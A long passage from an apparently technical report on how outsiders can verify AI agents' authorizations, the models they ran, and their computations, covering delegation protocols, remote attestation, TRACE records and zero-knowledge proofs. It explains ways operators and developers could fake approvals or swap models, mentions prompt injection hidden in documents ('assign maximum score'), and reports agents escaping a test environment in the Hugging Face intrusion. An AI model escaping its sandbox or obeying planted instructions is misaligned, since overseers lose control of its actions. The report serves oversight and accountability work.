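The IETF draft *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026) addresses the gap between what a user requests and what the agent gets permission to do. The user confirms a structured proposal at the authorization server. The agent may attach a reference to the user's original prompt, either a hash or an identifier. The server can then show the user the original request alongside the proposal and keep the reference in the final token for auditors. This would help a verifier discover, for example, that a user had asked for a summary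 but the agent had obtained permission to send the whole file. However, the reference is optional and comes from the agent, so a verifier who distrusts the agent needs another record of the prompt.

### Authenticated delegation and the AIMS draft

Tobin South and colleagues argued in *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (2025) that other parties should be able to verify who authorized an agent to act. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab describes their framework as a way for people to delegate authority securely, limit its scope, and keep clear chains of accountability. The design builds on OAuth, a widely used system for giving software limited access to an account, and OpenID Connect, a related system for signing in. It uses one token to identify the user, another to identify the agent, and a third to record what the user delegated. A verifier can then check whether the user gave the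 agent a particular task, as well as whose agent it is.

The IETF has begun to standardise a similar approach. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) described how agents could use existing protocols, including OAuth, instead of new ones. The IETF working group on workload identity adopted the draft and replaced it in September with one called AIMS (AI Identity Management System).

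The July text, IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), sets out how a user delegates authority:

1. The agent sends the user to the authorization server, typically in a web browser.
2. The user signs in, preferably with a phishing-resistant method such as a passkey, and approves the requested access.
3. The server gives the agent a code.
4. The agent proves its own identity to the server and exchanges the code for an access token.
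5. The agent presents the token to the service it wants to use, and the service decides whether to allow the request.

The token has separate fields for the agent and the user. An "on behalf of" label is evidence of delegation if it appears in a token that the authorization server signed, but only an assertion if it appears in the agent's log.

An agent can also obtain a token on its own behalf, without any user. That token is equally valid, so a successful signature check does not show that a person approved anything. P-7 excludes such tokens, so the verifier must find out how the agent obtained the one it used.

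Under the draft, confirmations that an agent's software collects during a task, such as a click in a chat window, "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant from the authorization server. After Alvarez clicked, the agent should have asked the server for approval, for example through a notification on Alvarez's phone, and the server would have granted or refused it. Zhao and colleagues quote the same rule from the September version.

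The IETF draft suggests a protocol for phone approvals, but it does not fit well when an agent needs confirmation in the middle of a task, and the draft acknowledges that more design work may be necessary. The draft also leaves policy to each deployment, so an operator could follow AIMS in full and never require a person to approve an email.

The draft's transaction tokens protect a transaction's details from later changes, but they don't show that a person approved those details. An access token usually permits many transactions. A service can exchange it for a short-lived token tied to a single transaction, including details such as the amount, so an attacker who steals the new token can't use it for a larger payment. But the service obtains this token after the agent has made its request. If the agent asks to pay 1,200 euros, the token can correctly contain that amount even though the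 manager allowed only 1,000.

Some of the draft's security advice also makes later checks harder. It recommends that services log a token's identifier or hash, because anyone who stole a log of complete tokens might be able to use them. Where privacy is a concern, it recommends opaque tokens, which a service can interpret only by asking the authorization server. Both recommendations are sensible, but months later the verifier may have only a reference to a grant whose contents exist nowhere but on the server. An operator that expects outside checks should therefore keep the server's signed record of each grant.

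All of this assumes an honest authorization server. An operator that runs its own server could create a grant that nobody approved. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), a proposal from the AI company Anthropic, has a related dependence. It adapts AIMS for platforms that host many agents for each customer, and the platform's own issuer signs the grant that an agent presents. The platform never reassigns an agent's identifier, so an old log entry cannot later appear to refer to a different agent. But the signature shows only that the platform identified its agent, so a verifier would still need separate evidence that a person had approved the agent's action.

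### Receipts that the user signs

Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, tries to remove the need to trust the operator as an intermediary. Before the agent starts, the operator shows the user its instructions for the agent, the proposed scope, any prohibitions and the time period. The user signs all of this with a private key. An append-only log then stores this signed receipt and returns a timestamp, and the agent may not act until it has confirmation from the log.

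The receipt lists the permitted actions, and all others are forbidden. It includes a hash of the operator's instructions, so changing them later produces a mismatch. Before each action, the agent runs up to fifteen checks, including checks of revocation, signature, validity period, scope and instructions. If an agent passes part of its authority to another, the second agent's receipt must fall within the validity period of the first agent's receipt, keep its prohibitions and permit fewer actions.

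For an outsider who suspects the operator, a grant signed by the user is better evidence than a log entry written by the operator. But the draft goes too far in claiming that anyone can use the public log to prove a departure from the instructions "without additional trust assumptions". The check compares the hash in the receipt with the hash of the current instructions, which someone has to supply. A dishonest operator could submit the original instructions to the check and give the agent different ones. To detect this, the verifier would need a record of what the model received, such as the model provider's copy of the request.

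The signature check has a similar weakness because it uses a public key contained in the receipt itself. An operator could generate a new key pair, sign a receipt with the private key and include the public key, and the check would pass. The verifier must know from an outside source that the public key belongs to the user.

The agent also runs the checks itself, so a logged pass is the operator's account of the result. An outsider can repeat some checks from preserved records, including those on the signature, scope and period. But the algorithm compares the period with the current time, so a verifier examining a March payment in October has to use the time of the payment instead.

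Other checks depend on information that the agent may not supply. One is meant to stop prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in a document. A receipt can list trusted sources of instructions, and the check rejects an action that came from any other source. But the published algorithm skips this check when an action has no stated source, so a verifier should treat a missing source as a gap in the evidence.

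In sub-delegation, a separate signature is supposed to link an agent's receipt to the parent receipt that authorized it. Nelson's description of the check requires this signature to be valid, but the algorithm tests it only if it is present. Software that followed the algorithm literally could accept a stranger's receipt that was falsely labelled as the child of a genuine one. The verifier should require a valid linking signature for every sub-delegated receipt.

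Revocation is particularly hard to check offline. The draft lets offline verifiers skip the check, provided they state this in the result, but the user can mark an important receipt so that offline verifiers must reject it. For a past action, the verifier needs to know whether the user had revoked the receipt before the agent acted. A registry that shows only the current status can't establish this, because the user may have revoked the receipt afterwards. The operator should therefore keep a signed, timestamped copy of the registry's response from the time of the action.

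Nelson's document is another individual Internet-Draft, and Nelson has an interest in its adoption because the project also offers a hosted version of the protocol. The weaknesses above show which records an operator would have to preserve alongside the receipts, but they don't rule out the basic idea.

### Signed mandates for payments

Argument binding suits payments because the amount and the payee determine most of a payment's effect. Companies already have one person approve a payment and another make it, and they record the approval independently. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, applies a comparable idea to agents' purchases, using signed records called mandates.

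In the protocol's original design, a user who is present for a purchase approves a cart mandate, which fixes the items and the price. A user who will be absent signs an intent mandate in advance, with conditions such as a price limit and a deadline. The agent can complete the purchase when those conditions are met. The payment network receives a separate mandate indicating that an agent took part.

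A cart mandate is much stronger evidence than an intent mandate that the user approved a particular purchase. If the user approved a cart costing 1,000 euros and the merchant charged 1,200, the verifier can see the difference. An intent mandate leaves the agent some choice, so the verifier has to check the final purchase against the user's conditions. A price limit is easy to check, but two honest readers might disagree about whether the agent complied with a request for "comfortable running shoes."

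Mandates also depend on the software that displays them. If a shopping app shows one price and asks the user's device to sign another, the signature is still valid. A separate trusted screen for approvals would reduce this risk, but the verifier would then need evidence that the user's device had one.

### Certificates for individual actions

*Proof-Carrying Agent Actions* (Wang, 2026) borrows the language of the earlier work on proofs but uses "proof" more loosely. It proposes a certificate for each important action, whether a shell command, a tool call or a step on a hosted platform. The certificate for an action a is C(a) = (E, Q_r, Q_h, P, I). E describes the action and its authorization in a standard form, Q_r contains receipts from the software that ran the action, and Q_h contains records of human approval. P holds the evidence needed to replay the decision, and I holds references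 that protect the records' integrity.

The certificate is an organised collection of evidence, whereas Appel and Felten required a formal proof that the permission follows from the grants. A complete certificate could still contain an approval from someone who had no right to give it, so the verifier has to run the seven checks on its contents.

Wang's most useful addition is a label for how much power an approval had to stop the action:

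| Wang's label | Circumstances | What the approval record supports |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-execution gate | The system could pause the action before it had any effect | A refusal could have prevented the action |
| Observe only | The evidence arrived after the action ended or the agent aborted it | No conclusion that the system could have stopped the action |
| Delegated runtime control | Another control system enforced the decision | A refusal could have prevented the action if that system's records confirm it |
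| Runtime controlled | The action ran without a mandatory review beforehand | No conclusion that review had to come first |

A firm that states "a person approves every external email" implies that the person approves each email before it is sent. If its software only notified Alvarez after each email was sent, the log might still contain an approval for every one, but none of those approvals could have prevented a disclosure. Certificates also record whether the destination was public and whose account the agent used, so a reader could distinguish an email to the press from one to the client's own lawyer.

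The evidence for the system is limited. Wang tested it on 96 traces from 24 starting cases across four types of agent software. Removing information about destinations and accounts made the system worse at deciding how to handle actions, and removing the approval labels changed its decisions about review. Wang's company built both the system and the benchmark, and the benchmark is not public, so these results do not show how the certificates would perform in an outside investigation. The company's product also has final control over approvals and the export of evidence, so the verifier must trust it too.

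### What a valid grant leaves open

The grant for tx-19 shows that the server recorded an approval under Alvarez's account for a particular recipient and file, but not what Alvarez understood. A person can't tell from a hash which document it identifies, so Alvarez relied on the approval screen to show the right one. If the screen had shown a harmless letter while the grant contained the hash of a confidential report, the recipient, hash and signature would all still match.

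The EU AI Act also separates these matters. Article 14 requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand the systems' limitations and stay aware of automation bias. Zhao and colleagues point out that a log of confirmations doesn't show that overseers can do either. These duties apply from December 2027 for some systems and from August 2028 for others. They cover an email agent only if its use or product makes it high-risk.

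Approval can also become routine. If a server log shows 300 separate approvals in ten minutes, the person had an average of two seconds for each. The grants may all satisfy P-7, which does not require careful reading, but a client would have good reason to doubt the broader statement that a person approves every email. A verifier can report the number of approvals, the time between request and approval, and the share of requests that the person refused. None of these figures proves inattention, because a quick approval may follow a long discussion elsewhere, and a low refusal rate may mean that the agent makes sensible requests.

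Some tools make it easier to approve an agent's scope without reviewing it. Nelson's protocol can run an agent in a test environment, observe what it does and draft a matching scope with a plain-language summary for the user to approve. It also has a guided mode that observes, drafts, approves and finalises in one automatic sequence. The receipt has the same structure either way. Its metadata includes the number of observations and any risks the software flagged, but these do not show whether a person read the summary.

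Finally, the server's record could be authentic but wrong. Its signature identifies the server that made it, but not the person who gave the approval. A colleague might have used Alvarez's unlocked laptop, or an administrator might have entered the approval by hand. Passkeys make it harder to steal a login but do not prevent either of these. If Alvarez denies approving tx-19, the verifier would need evidence that the server did not produce, because a second copy of the server's log would add nothing. One example is the record on Alvarez's phone of an approval request and the response to it.

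## Check which software and model ran

A grant from the authorization server identifies the agent that may use it, but not the software running under that name. The firm could have documented one model and approval gate but been running different ones when the agent sent tx-23.

The agent's log can't prove which model ran. An entry such as "model: Llama 3.1 8B" is a label that the harness writes, often from a settings file. If an engineer loads a cheaper model or a further-trained copy of the same model, the label stays the same until someone edits it. A signature protects the label from later changes but doesn't show which weights ran.

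OPAQUE (2026), a vendor of confidential computing, points out that a company can hold a model's weights and control the servers without being able to prove that the approved model ran unmodified. Policy checks have the same weakness. The PyPI page for *cMCP*, a program that screens agents' tool calls, describes how an administrator could replace a policy file after it was approved. A program that compares hashes might not catch this, because it runs on an operating system the same administrator controls.

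### Remote attestation step by step

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that even the computer's owner should be unable to read or alter. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP can each protect a whole virtual machine this way. The hardware encrypts the virtual machine's memory and can issue a signed report of the software it loaded. Remote attestation means obtaining that report and checking it from elsewhere.

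Suppose the firm runs its email agent's approval gate in a TEE on a rented server, and a client wants to know whether the gate is the version the firm documented.

1. Before the gate starts, the hardware hashes the firmware and software that it loads and combines the hashes into a single value, the measurement. A common rule is new value = H(old value ‖ H(component)), so changing a component or the loading order changes the result.
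2. The gate creates a key pair inside the TEE and passes the public key to the hardware.
3. The client sends a nonce, a random number that nobody has used before.
4. The processor puts the measurement, the public key and the nonce in a report, and signs it with a secret key that should never leave the hardware.
5. The client checks the report.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) lists three tests for the last step. The signature must be valid under the manufacturer's certificates, the measurement must match a reference value the client trusts, and the nonce must be fresh.

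If the reference value for version 3 of the gate is 8c1f and an administrator installs a copy without the approval check, the measurement might change to 41d0, and the new report would fail the second test. An old report containing 8c1f would pass the second test but fail the third because its nonce is old.

The public key connects the report to later records. The matching secret key exists only inside the TEE, so a decision signed with it came from the gate that the hardware measured. Without that link, the firm could get a good report from the approved gate on one machine and send its emails through another machine.

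Checking the model takes a further step because its weights are often too large for the software image. The loaded software reads the weights in afterwards, hashes them and has the hash included in a report. The client therefore relies on that software to hash the weights it actually uses, which is a good reason to publish the software's source code.

### Who does what under RFC 9334

The IETF's *RFC 9334* (2023) is the standard description of remote attestation. Its "verifier" is a program or service that appraises the evidence, whereas the regulator or client who wants an answer is the "relying party".

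| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The server that runs the gate |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the expected measurements | The developer of the gate |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | An attestation service |
| Relying party | Decides what to do with the result | The client |

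One organisation can fill several of these roles. If the firm runs the attestation service, a signed "pass" from that service is only the firm's own claim. The client should then obtain the original report and repeat the appraisal.

The IETF describes two ways to route the evidence. In the passport model, the attester sends the evidence to a service that appraises it, then shows the result to relying parties. In the background-check model, the relying party receives the evidence and sends it to the service. A client who distrusts the firm is better off with the background-check model, because the client can choose the service.

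Under either model, a dispute about the past requires evidence from that time. A client who first asks in October can't have sent a nonce in March, so the firm would need a March report that answered an independent party's nonce, together with the gate's signed decisions, the certificates and the reference values from that time. An operator who expects disputes has to arrange for an independent party to send nonces while the agent is running.

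### Attestable Audits

In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used remote attestation to show how a model had scored on a safety test. Their design suits cases where the developer won't release the model's weights and the auditor won't release the test questions.

The developer and the auditor each check the TEE's report and then encrypt their material for the key inside it. The software in the TEE hashes the model, the test code and the test data, runs the test in a sandbox and produces a single result. An attestation that links the three hashes to the result goes into a public transparency log. When the developer later offers the model to users, another TEE loads the weights only if their hash matches that of the tested model. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the model, its score, the prompt and the reply.

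The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. The researchers gave it 500 prompts per benchmark. MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, another benchmark tests summarisation, and ToxicChat tests responses to toxic or manipulative prompts.

| | Processor with enclave | Processor without enclave | GPU without enclave |
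|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| MMLU accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Summary similarity score | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic output rate | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave made little difference to the scores. The GPU did better on the first two benchmarks because it ran the model at higher precision and with a different context size. Cost and speed are the main obstacles. At 1.84 tokens per second, a 300-token reply takes nearly three minutes.

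By the paper's own prices, inference in the enclave cost about 48 times as much as inference on the GPU. The introduction's figure of 21.7 times is for the processor without the enclave. The researchers expect an overhead as small as five times on GPUs that support confidential computing, but left that version for future work.

A third party who trusts the hardware can confirm that a model with a certain hash got a certain score on a test with a certain hash. The test's hash doesn't show whether the questions were good. The third party depends on the auditor and the regulator for that, who agree on the test beforehand.

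The design also lets a developer test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with an attestation that the compressed model came from the full one. The attestation does not establish that the two models behave alike.

A developer could also mislead a verifier by repeating a test and withholding the weaker results. MMLU accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 52.6% across three processor set-ups, and the researchers attribute such small differences to random sampling. Selective reporting might therefore add a few points to a score, so a verifier should ask for the results of every run.

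Amazon both hosts the prototype and makes its protected hardware, so the attestation gives little assurance to a verifier who distrusts Amazon. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on hardware from several makers and letting each party choose which attestation to trust. This would weaken confidentiality, because a flaw in any one system could leak the model's weights or the test questions.

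### An application to grant funding

Public funding agencies face a similar conflict. An agency that uses a language model to help score proposals may want to hide the model and its scoring rubric so that applicants don't tailor their proposals to them. But a rejected applicant may want proof that the agency used the declared model on the whole proposal.

Bicakci proposes that the agency keep an "attested evaluation bundle" for each proposal. The bundle contains a hash of the file the applicant submitted, a hash of the cleaned text the model received, the measurement of the model and rubric, the time, and the signed output. An appeal board could check the bundle without showing the applicant the rubric.

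The cleaning is needed because an applicant could hide instructions such as "assign maximum score" in white text or in a PDF's metadata. Software removes hidden content and lists anything suspicious in a report that becomes part of the bundle. But this software runs outside the TEE, so an agency could also remove a paragraph that favoured the applicant. The first hash would still match the applicant's file, and the second would match the shortened text. The appeal board could detect the omission only by cleaning the original file again with the same software and comparing the hashes.

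Bicakci proposes a design and deliberately keeps the claim narrow: "Remote attestation does not certify that the model made a good decision." If the rubric is biased against small universities, the bundle will still show that the agency applied it correctly.

### TRACE: a common record for agents

Unlike an evaluation, which produces a single output, an agent may make hundreds of tool calls under a policy. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open specification for a record that covers these calls. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced on 25 August that it would provide neutral governance for the specification, which OPAQUE developed with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute and contributed to the foundation. The foundation also named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) later reported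 that the foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

TRACE takes its roles from RFC 9334 and its format from RFC 9711, which defines the Entity Attestation Token, a standard container for signed claims about a device or its software. PyPI's *TRACE v0.1* gives a sample record, and a verifier would ask different questions about each of the record's main fields.

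| Field | Contents | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, name, version and hash of the weights | Who computed the hash, and from what? |
| Runtime | Type of TEE and its measurement | Who published the reference value? |
| Policy | Hash of the policy files, version and enforcement mode | Could the policy block a call? |
| Data class | A label such as "confidential" | Who assigned it? |
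| Tool transcript | Number of tool calls and a hash of their record | Does the record include the arguments? |
| Build provenance | How the developer built the software | Can anyone repeat the build? |
| Appraisal | Result of the attestation check and who made it | Is that party independent of the operator? |

cMCP, the reference implementation, is a gateway that checks each tool call against a written policy. The policy hash alone doesn't show that the gateway would have stopped tx-23, because the same policy files can run in any of three enforcement modes. Enforcing mode blocks forbidden calls, advisory mode logs them and lets them through, and silent mode lets them through without logging them. The gateway can also run without a TEE for testing. Its receipts then have a signature but no hardware proof, according to the project's later documentation, AgenTrust's *cMCP (Confidential MCP)*.

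The model field needs particular care. *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* (Siddique, 2026) explains that a record currently covers which tools the agent called, how the policy decided each call and which policy files the gateway had loaded. Siddique works for OPAQUE and has no reason to understate what a record covers. A gateway that passes messages to and from a remote model never sees the weights, so it can't hash them. Unless the model's provider supplies its own attestation, the weights hash in a TRACE record is only an assertion, even though the record is signed.

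To protect privacy, the transcript leaves out details such as an email's recipient, as an Acta receipt does. Its entries list only the tool's name, the class of data and the decision, so checking a claim about emails still requires the mail gateway's log.

Much about TRACE also remains unproven in practice. At the end of July, cMCP was still a developer preview. Siddique reports that its checking software had passed tests on a genuine AMD report from Microsoft's cloud and a genuine Intel report from Google's, but the project had not yet validated a third type of hardware in the same way. It was still working on publishing records in a transparency log, and planned to cover tool servers' responses and confidential GPUs later. The Linux Foundation cites nearly 135,000 downloads of the software in ten weeks, but that doesn't show how many firms have used a TRACE record to settle a dispute.

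### Which AI services offer attested inference

Most agents use a model that another company hosts, so their operators can't attest to the model themselves. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examines what major providers offer, based on their documentation as of 22 May 2026. It excludes Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service because that service's features largely overlap with OpenAI's. Bicakci describes a separate Azure service for confidential inference.

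| Provider | Attested inference for hosted models |
|---|---|
| Google | Offers protected virtual machines and an attestation service, but Vertex AI doesn't expose attestation for Gemini or partner models |
| Amazon | Offers Nitro Enclaves, but Bedrock doesn't expose attested inference |
| Anthropic | None documented |
| OpenAI | None documented |
| Microsoft Azure | Confidential AI Inferencing runs a model in an Intel TDX machine under an attestation policy that outsiders can check |

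Bicakci also mentions that Anthropic has published a technical approach to confidential inference. This is consistent with the table, because a customer can't obtain an attestation from a published design.

Ansari rates attested inference as "near-term", meaning roughly two to three years away, and attributes the delay to providers' product decisions, not missing technology. Ansari gives a certificate for every output a lower rating, "requires R&D", meaning roughly five to ten years. Schnabl and colleagues had already designed such a certificate, so that rating seems cautious, but their prototype used a small model and was very slow. A second rater checked Ansari's ratings for seven of the paper's twenty mechanisms and agreed exactly on five.

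When an agent uses Claude, GPT or Gemini through an ordinary interface, the operator can attest to its own gateway but must rely on the provider's statement about which model ran. An operator who needs hardware evidence of the model can use a service such as Azure's or run an open-weight model in a TEE. Providers may add hardware attestation at any time, so a verifier should check documentation from the time of the claim.

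### What a matching measurement leaves open

A hash identifies a model but doesn't show whether it behaves well. If the documented model tends to send files to the wrong people, attestation will still succeed as long as the firm ran that model.

The measurement also describes what the machine loaded, not everything that happened afterwards. After a perfect report, an agent may still read a document with hidden instructions, or an attacker may exploit a flaw in software that the hardware measured correctly. cMCP produces a fresh attestation when its policy reloads, which covers one kind of later change. MITRE's *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation* states that continuous attestation at runtime "remains largely undefined". A draft that MITRE released for public review in July 2026 treats the hardware platform, the software image and the running system (the operating system's kernel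 and the running applications) as three layers of evidence.

OPAQUE presents the July intrusion at Hugging Face as a reason to adopt TRACE. Attestation could have confirmed which models and controls OpenAI had loaded, but the main questions afterwards were what the agents did and why. By OPAQUE's own account, the models found an unexpected path out of their test environment. A gateway records only the calls that pass through it, so it might have missed the most important ones.

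Someone has to publish the reference value, 8c1f, and explain which software it represents. If only the firm does this, a match shows only that the gate is whatever software the firm calls version 3. Schnabl and colleagues propose publishing the software image and build scripts so that outsiders can rebuild the software and compute the value themselves. Anyone can download and hash the weights of an open-weight model, but outsiders usually depend on the developer for a closed model's hash, and the developer may also be the party under investigation.

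### Trust in the hardware and its maker

Every step above depends on the processor measuring accurately and keeping its signing key secret. The manufacturer designs the chip and also certifies it, using the manufacturer's own root keys.

Manufacturers also make mistakes. In February 2025, Google found a flaw in how AMD checked updates to its processors' internal code, according to a timeline by the security blog Unmitigated Risk. The flaw allowed malicious code to load on systems that SEV-SNP was meant to protect. Attestation reports cover the firmware, so a verifier can reject versions with known flaws. If the report is several months old, the verifier should also check for flaws found since then.

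Physical attacks are harder to defend against. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that requires physical access to the server. Siddique acknowledges that it extracted attestation keys from fully updated Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP systems. Someone with such a key can sign a report for software that never ran. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes a forged report with nonsensical measurements that passed at Intel's highest trust level. NVIDIA's GPU attestation relies on the same protected machines, and the TEE.fail researchers told SecurityWeek that their attack broke it too.

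Intel maintained in its reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), that physical attacks of this type were outside the scope of its protection. It had taken the same position on two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM. The Hacker News' *New TEE.fail Side-Channel Attack* (2025) reported that AMD also called physical attacks out of scope and said it had no plans to provide mitigations. The article reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. The researchers recommended software countermeasures but warned that these would probably be expensive.

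The makers' position is reasonable for a customer who rents a server from a reputable cloud company and mainly fears remote intruders. It is much less helpful to a verifier who suspects the operator, because an operator with its own servers has the physical access that Intel and AMD exclude from the threats they protect against. Marketing has added to the confusion. For example, Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) quotes NVIDIA's claim to protect against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

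A verifier should therefore ask where the machine was and who could open it. A report from a server in the firm's own office is weak evidence of what the firm ran, because the firm could have tampered with the machine. A report from an independent data centre is stronger if the data centre has no reason to help the firm. Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust the chip, but they need far more computing power.

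Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that governments should aim for assurance that tampering will be detected, comparable to international nuclear inspections, rather than expect tamperproof hardware. For the firm's approval gate, a modest version would be a sealed server in someone else's building, with a log of every visit, which the firm can't edit.

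## Check a computation without seeing the model or the data

A verifier who suspects that the operator tampered with the server can't rely on the server's hardware report, but other methods check the computation itself. The operator can commit to a model in advance and later prove that a result came from that model, or a third party can repeat some of the work. If the system has a public interface, outsiders can also test whether the model behind it has changed.

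Operators have commercial reasons to change a model without telling customers. *VeriLLM* (2025) lists several ways to do this, including lowering numerical precision, pruning weights and altering prompts. Any of these can change the output, but the customer sees only the reply, which still reads well.

### Commit to the rule before using it

Suppose a bank scores 10,000 loan applications with a confidential rule, and a rejected applicant suspects that the bank changed the rule for her. The bank can prepare for this with a commitment, a published value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. Before the first application arrives, the bank picks a random number r and publishes c = H(r ‖ rule). In a dispute, it gives r and the rule to a court expert, who recomputes c.

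The bank can't find a second rule that gives the same c, so it can't switch to a different rule later. Like the salt in an Acta receipt, r stops outsiders from discovering the rule by hashing likely candidates.

An outside log or time-stamping authority has to confirm when the bank published the commitment c. The bank could also commit to ten rules and later open whichever one suits it, so every decision letter should include the commitment that applies.

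Opening the commitment shows that the rule existed in advance, but not that the bank used it. The expert could apply the rule to this applicant's file, but would need the other applicants' files to check whether the bank treated them the same way.

Joshua Kroll and colleagues proposed a solution in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article that combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs. Their goal is "procedural regularity", meaning that the decision maker fixes one procedure in advance and applies it to everyone. For the bank, the method would work as follows:

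1. The bank publishes a commitment to its rule.
2. For each applicant, it publishes commitments to the applicant's data and to the decision.
3. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the committed decision.
4. The applicant receives the opening of her own two commitments and checks that the data and decision are hers.
5. Anyone can check that all 10,000 proofs refer to the same rule.

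The article also covers decisions that involve chance, such as the US visa lottery. An official could follow the rule in every draw and still rig the result by redrawing the random numbers until a friend wins. To prevent this, the official has to commit to a starting number in advance and combine it with randomness from a source that nobody in the office controls.

Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, since a reader of the code still can't tell whether it produced a given decision. Their method makes it possible to check this, but it doesn't show that the rule is fair, since a bank can apply an unfair rule consistently.

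### How a proof of inference works

Inference means running a trained model on an input. A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that the model behind a given commitment produces a given output from a given input, without revealing the model's weights. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Cordeiro Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) writes the statement as C(x, w) = y, where C is the computation, x is the public input, w is the secret data (such as the weights), and y is the public output.

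A single artificial neuron is enough to show the steps. It has secret weights 2 and −3 and a secret constant 1, and it receives the inputs 5 and 2.

1. **Commit.** The operator publishes a commitment to the weights and the constant.
2. **Fix the arithmetic.** The operator converts the model to whole numbers with exact rounding rules, because the proof needs one correct answer.
3. **Write constraints.** The computation becomes a list of small equations: a = 2 × 5 = 10, b = −3 × 2 = −6, and s = a + b + 1 = 5. The neuron then outputs the larger of s and 0. Addition and multiplication can't express that choice directly, so the operator shows that the pair (5, 5) appears in a public table of permitted inputs and outputs.
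4. **Prove.** The operator commits to all the intermediate values, encodes them as polynomials, and answers checks at random points.
5. **Verify.** The verifier checks the answers against the input, the output and the commitment.

The random checks work because two different polynomials of degree d or less can agree at no more than d points. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses checks of degree at most 19 and draws each point from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities, so a false value has almost no chance of passing. The operator derives the points from a hash of everything it has already committed to, so the verifier doesn't need to take part in producing the proof and can check it months later.

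These systems calculate modulo a prime number, so an operator could pass off a false sum as correct in the third step. Modulo 101, for example, 60 + 60 equals 19. Solberg's system uses a prime close to 2³¹ and adds limits to every equation so that the numbers can't wrap around.

*NanoZK* (2026) splits the proof by layer so that many machines can work on it at once, and uses hashes to link each layer's output to the next layer's input. The verifier also compares the commitment with the one for the announced model. Without this comparison, the verifier would know only that some model had produced the reply.

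### ZKMLOps and small models

Scaramuzza and colleagues built ZKMLOps, an audit procedure based on such proofs. In their example, a financial institution has to show an auditor that an approved, confidential model produced its credit risk scores. The commitment covers the compiled equations, the converted weights and the lookup tables, so updating a single weight changes the commitment. A Merkle root fixes the set of approved inputs, and the institution proves that the input it used belongs to that set.

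They measured proofs for small models on an Apple M4 Pro workstation.

| Model | Parameters | Proof software | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 110 | ezkl | 0.61 s | 0.16 s | 33.2 KB |
| Logistic regression | 110 | snarkjs | 0.41 s | 0.33 s | 20.7 KB |
| Small neural network for credit data | 7,800 | ezkl | 0.74 s | 0.15 s | 20.8 KB |

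Five versions of an image model, ranging from 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters, each took between 7.7 and 7.9 seconds to prove. The times hardly differed because the software padded every version to the same size.

A logistic regression takes 4.7 microseconds to run, and proving the result takes 0.61 seconds, about 100,000 times as long. The bank could still prove all 10,000 loan scores in under two hours, so for a model of this size, computing time is not a good reason to refuse.

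Converting the model to whole numbers can change a score by up to one part in a thousand, so an applicant who originally scored 0.6003 might fall just below a cutoff of 0.600. The proof would be valid for the converted model, so the bank should make its decisions with that version.

Scaramuzza and colleagues also describe a "deployment integrity gap", in which the bank could prove results from the approved model whenever an auditor asks but use another model for its customers, much as Volkswagen's software behaved differently during emissions tests. Their remedies include attestation of the running service and a hash chain of every input and output it handles. Attaching a proof to each applicant's decision letter would also work, because the applicant could compare the two.

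### Proofs for large language models

Language models can be millions of times larger than the credit model. In April 2026, Bicakci called proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters computationally prohibitive. Results from November 2026 show that such proofs are now feasible for some uses.

Anthropic released FlashProve on 2 November. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the company built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare and tested it on Llama 4 Maverick. That model has 400 billion parameters but uses about 17 billion for each token, the piece of text a language model reads or writes at one step. Solberg's system, Sable, came out the same month. The table compares both with zkLLM, a 2024 system that *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*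 (2026) used as its baseline.

| System | Model | Hardware for proving | Speed | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | Not stated here | 388.3 s per inference | 183 kB | 2.36 s |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400B | One H100 GPU and 24 CPU cores | About 110 tokens per second | 18.78 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17 s on 24 threads |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 134.8 MiB | 18.8 s on one CPU core |
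| Sable | Qwen3-30B-A3B | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU | 84.7 s for 4,096 tokens | 106.2 MiB | 20.2 s on one CPU core |

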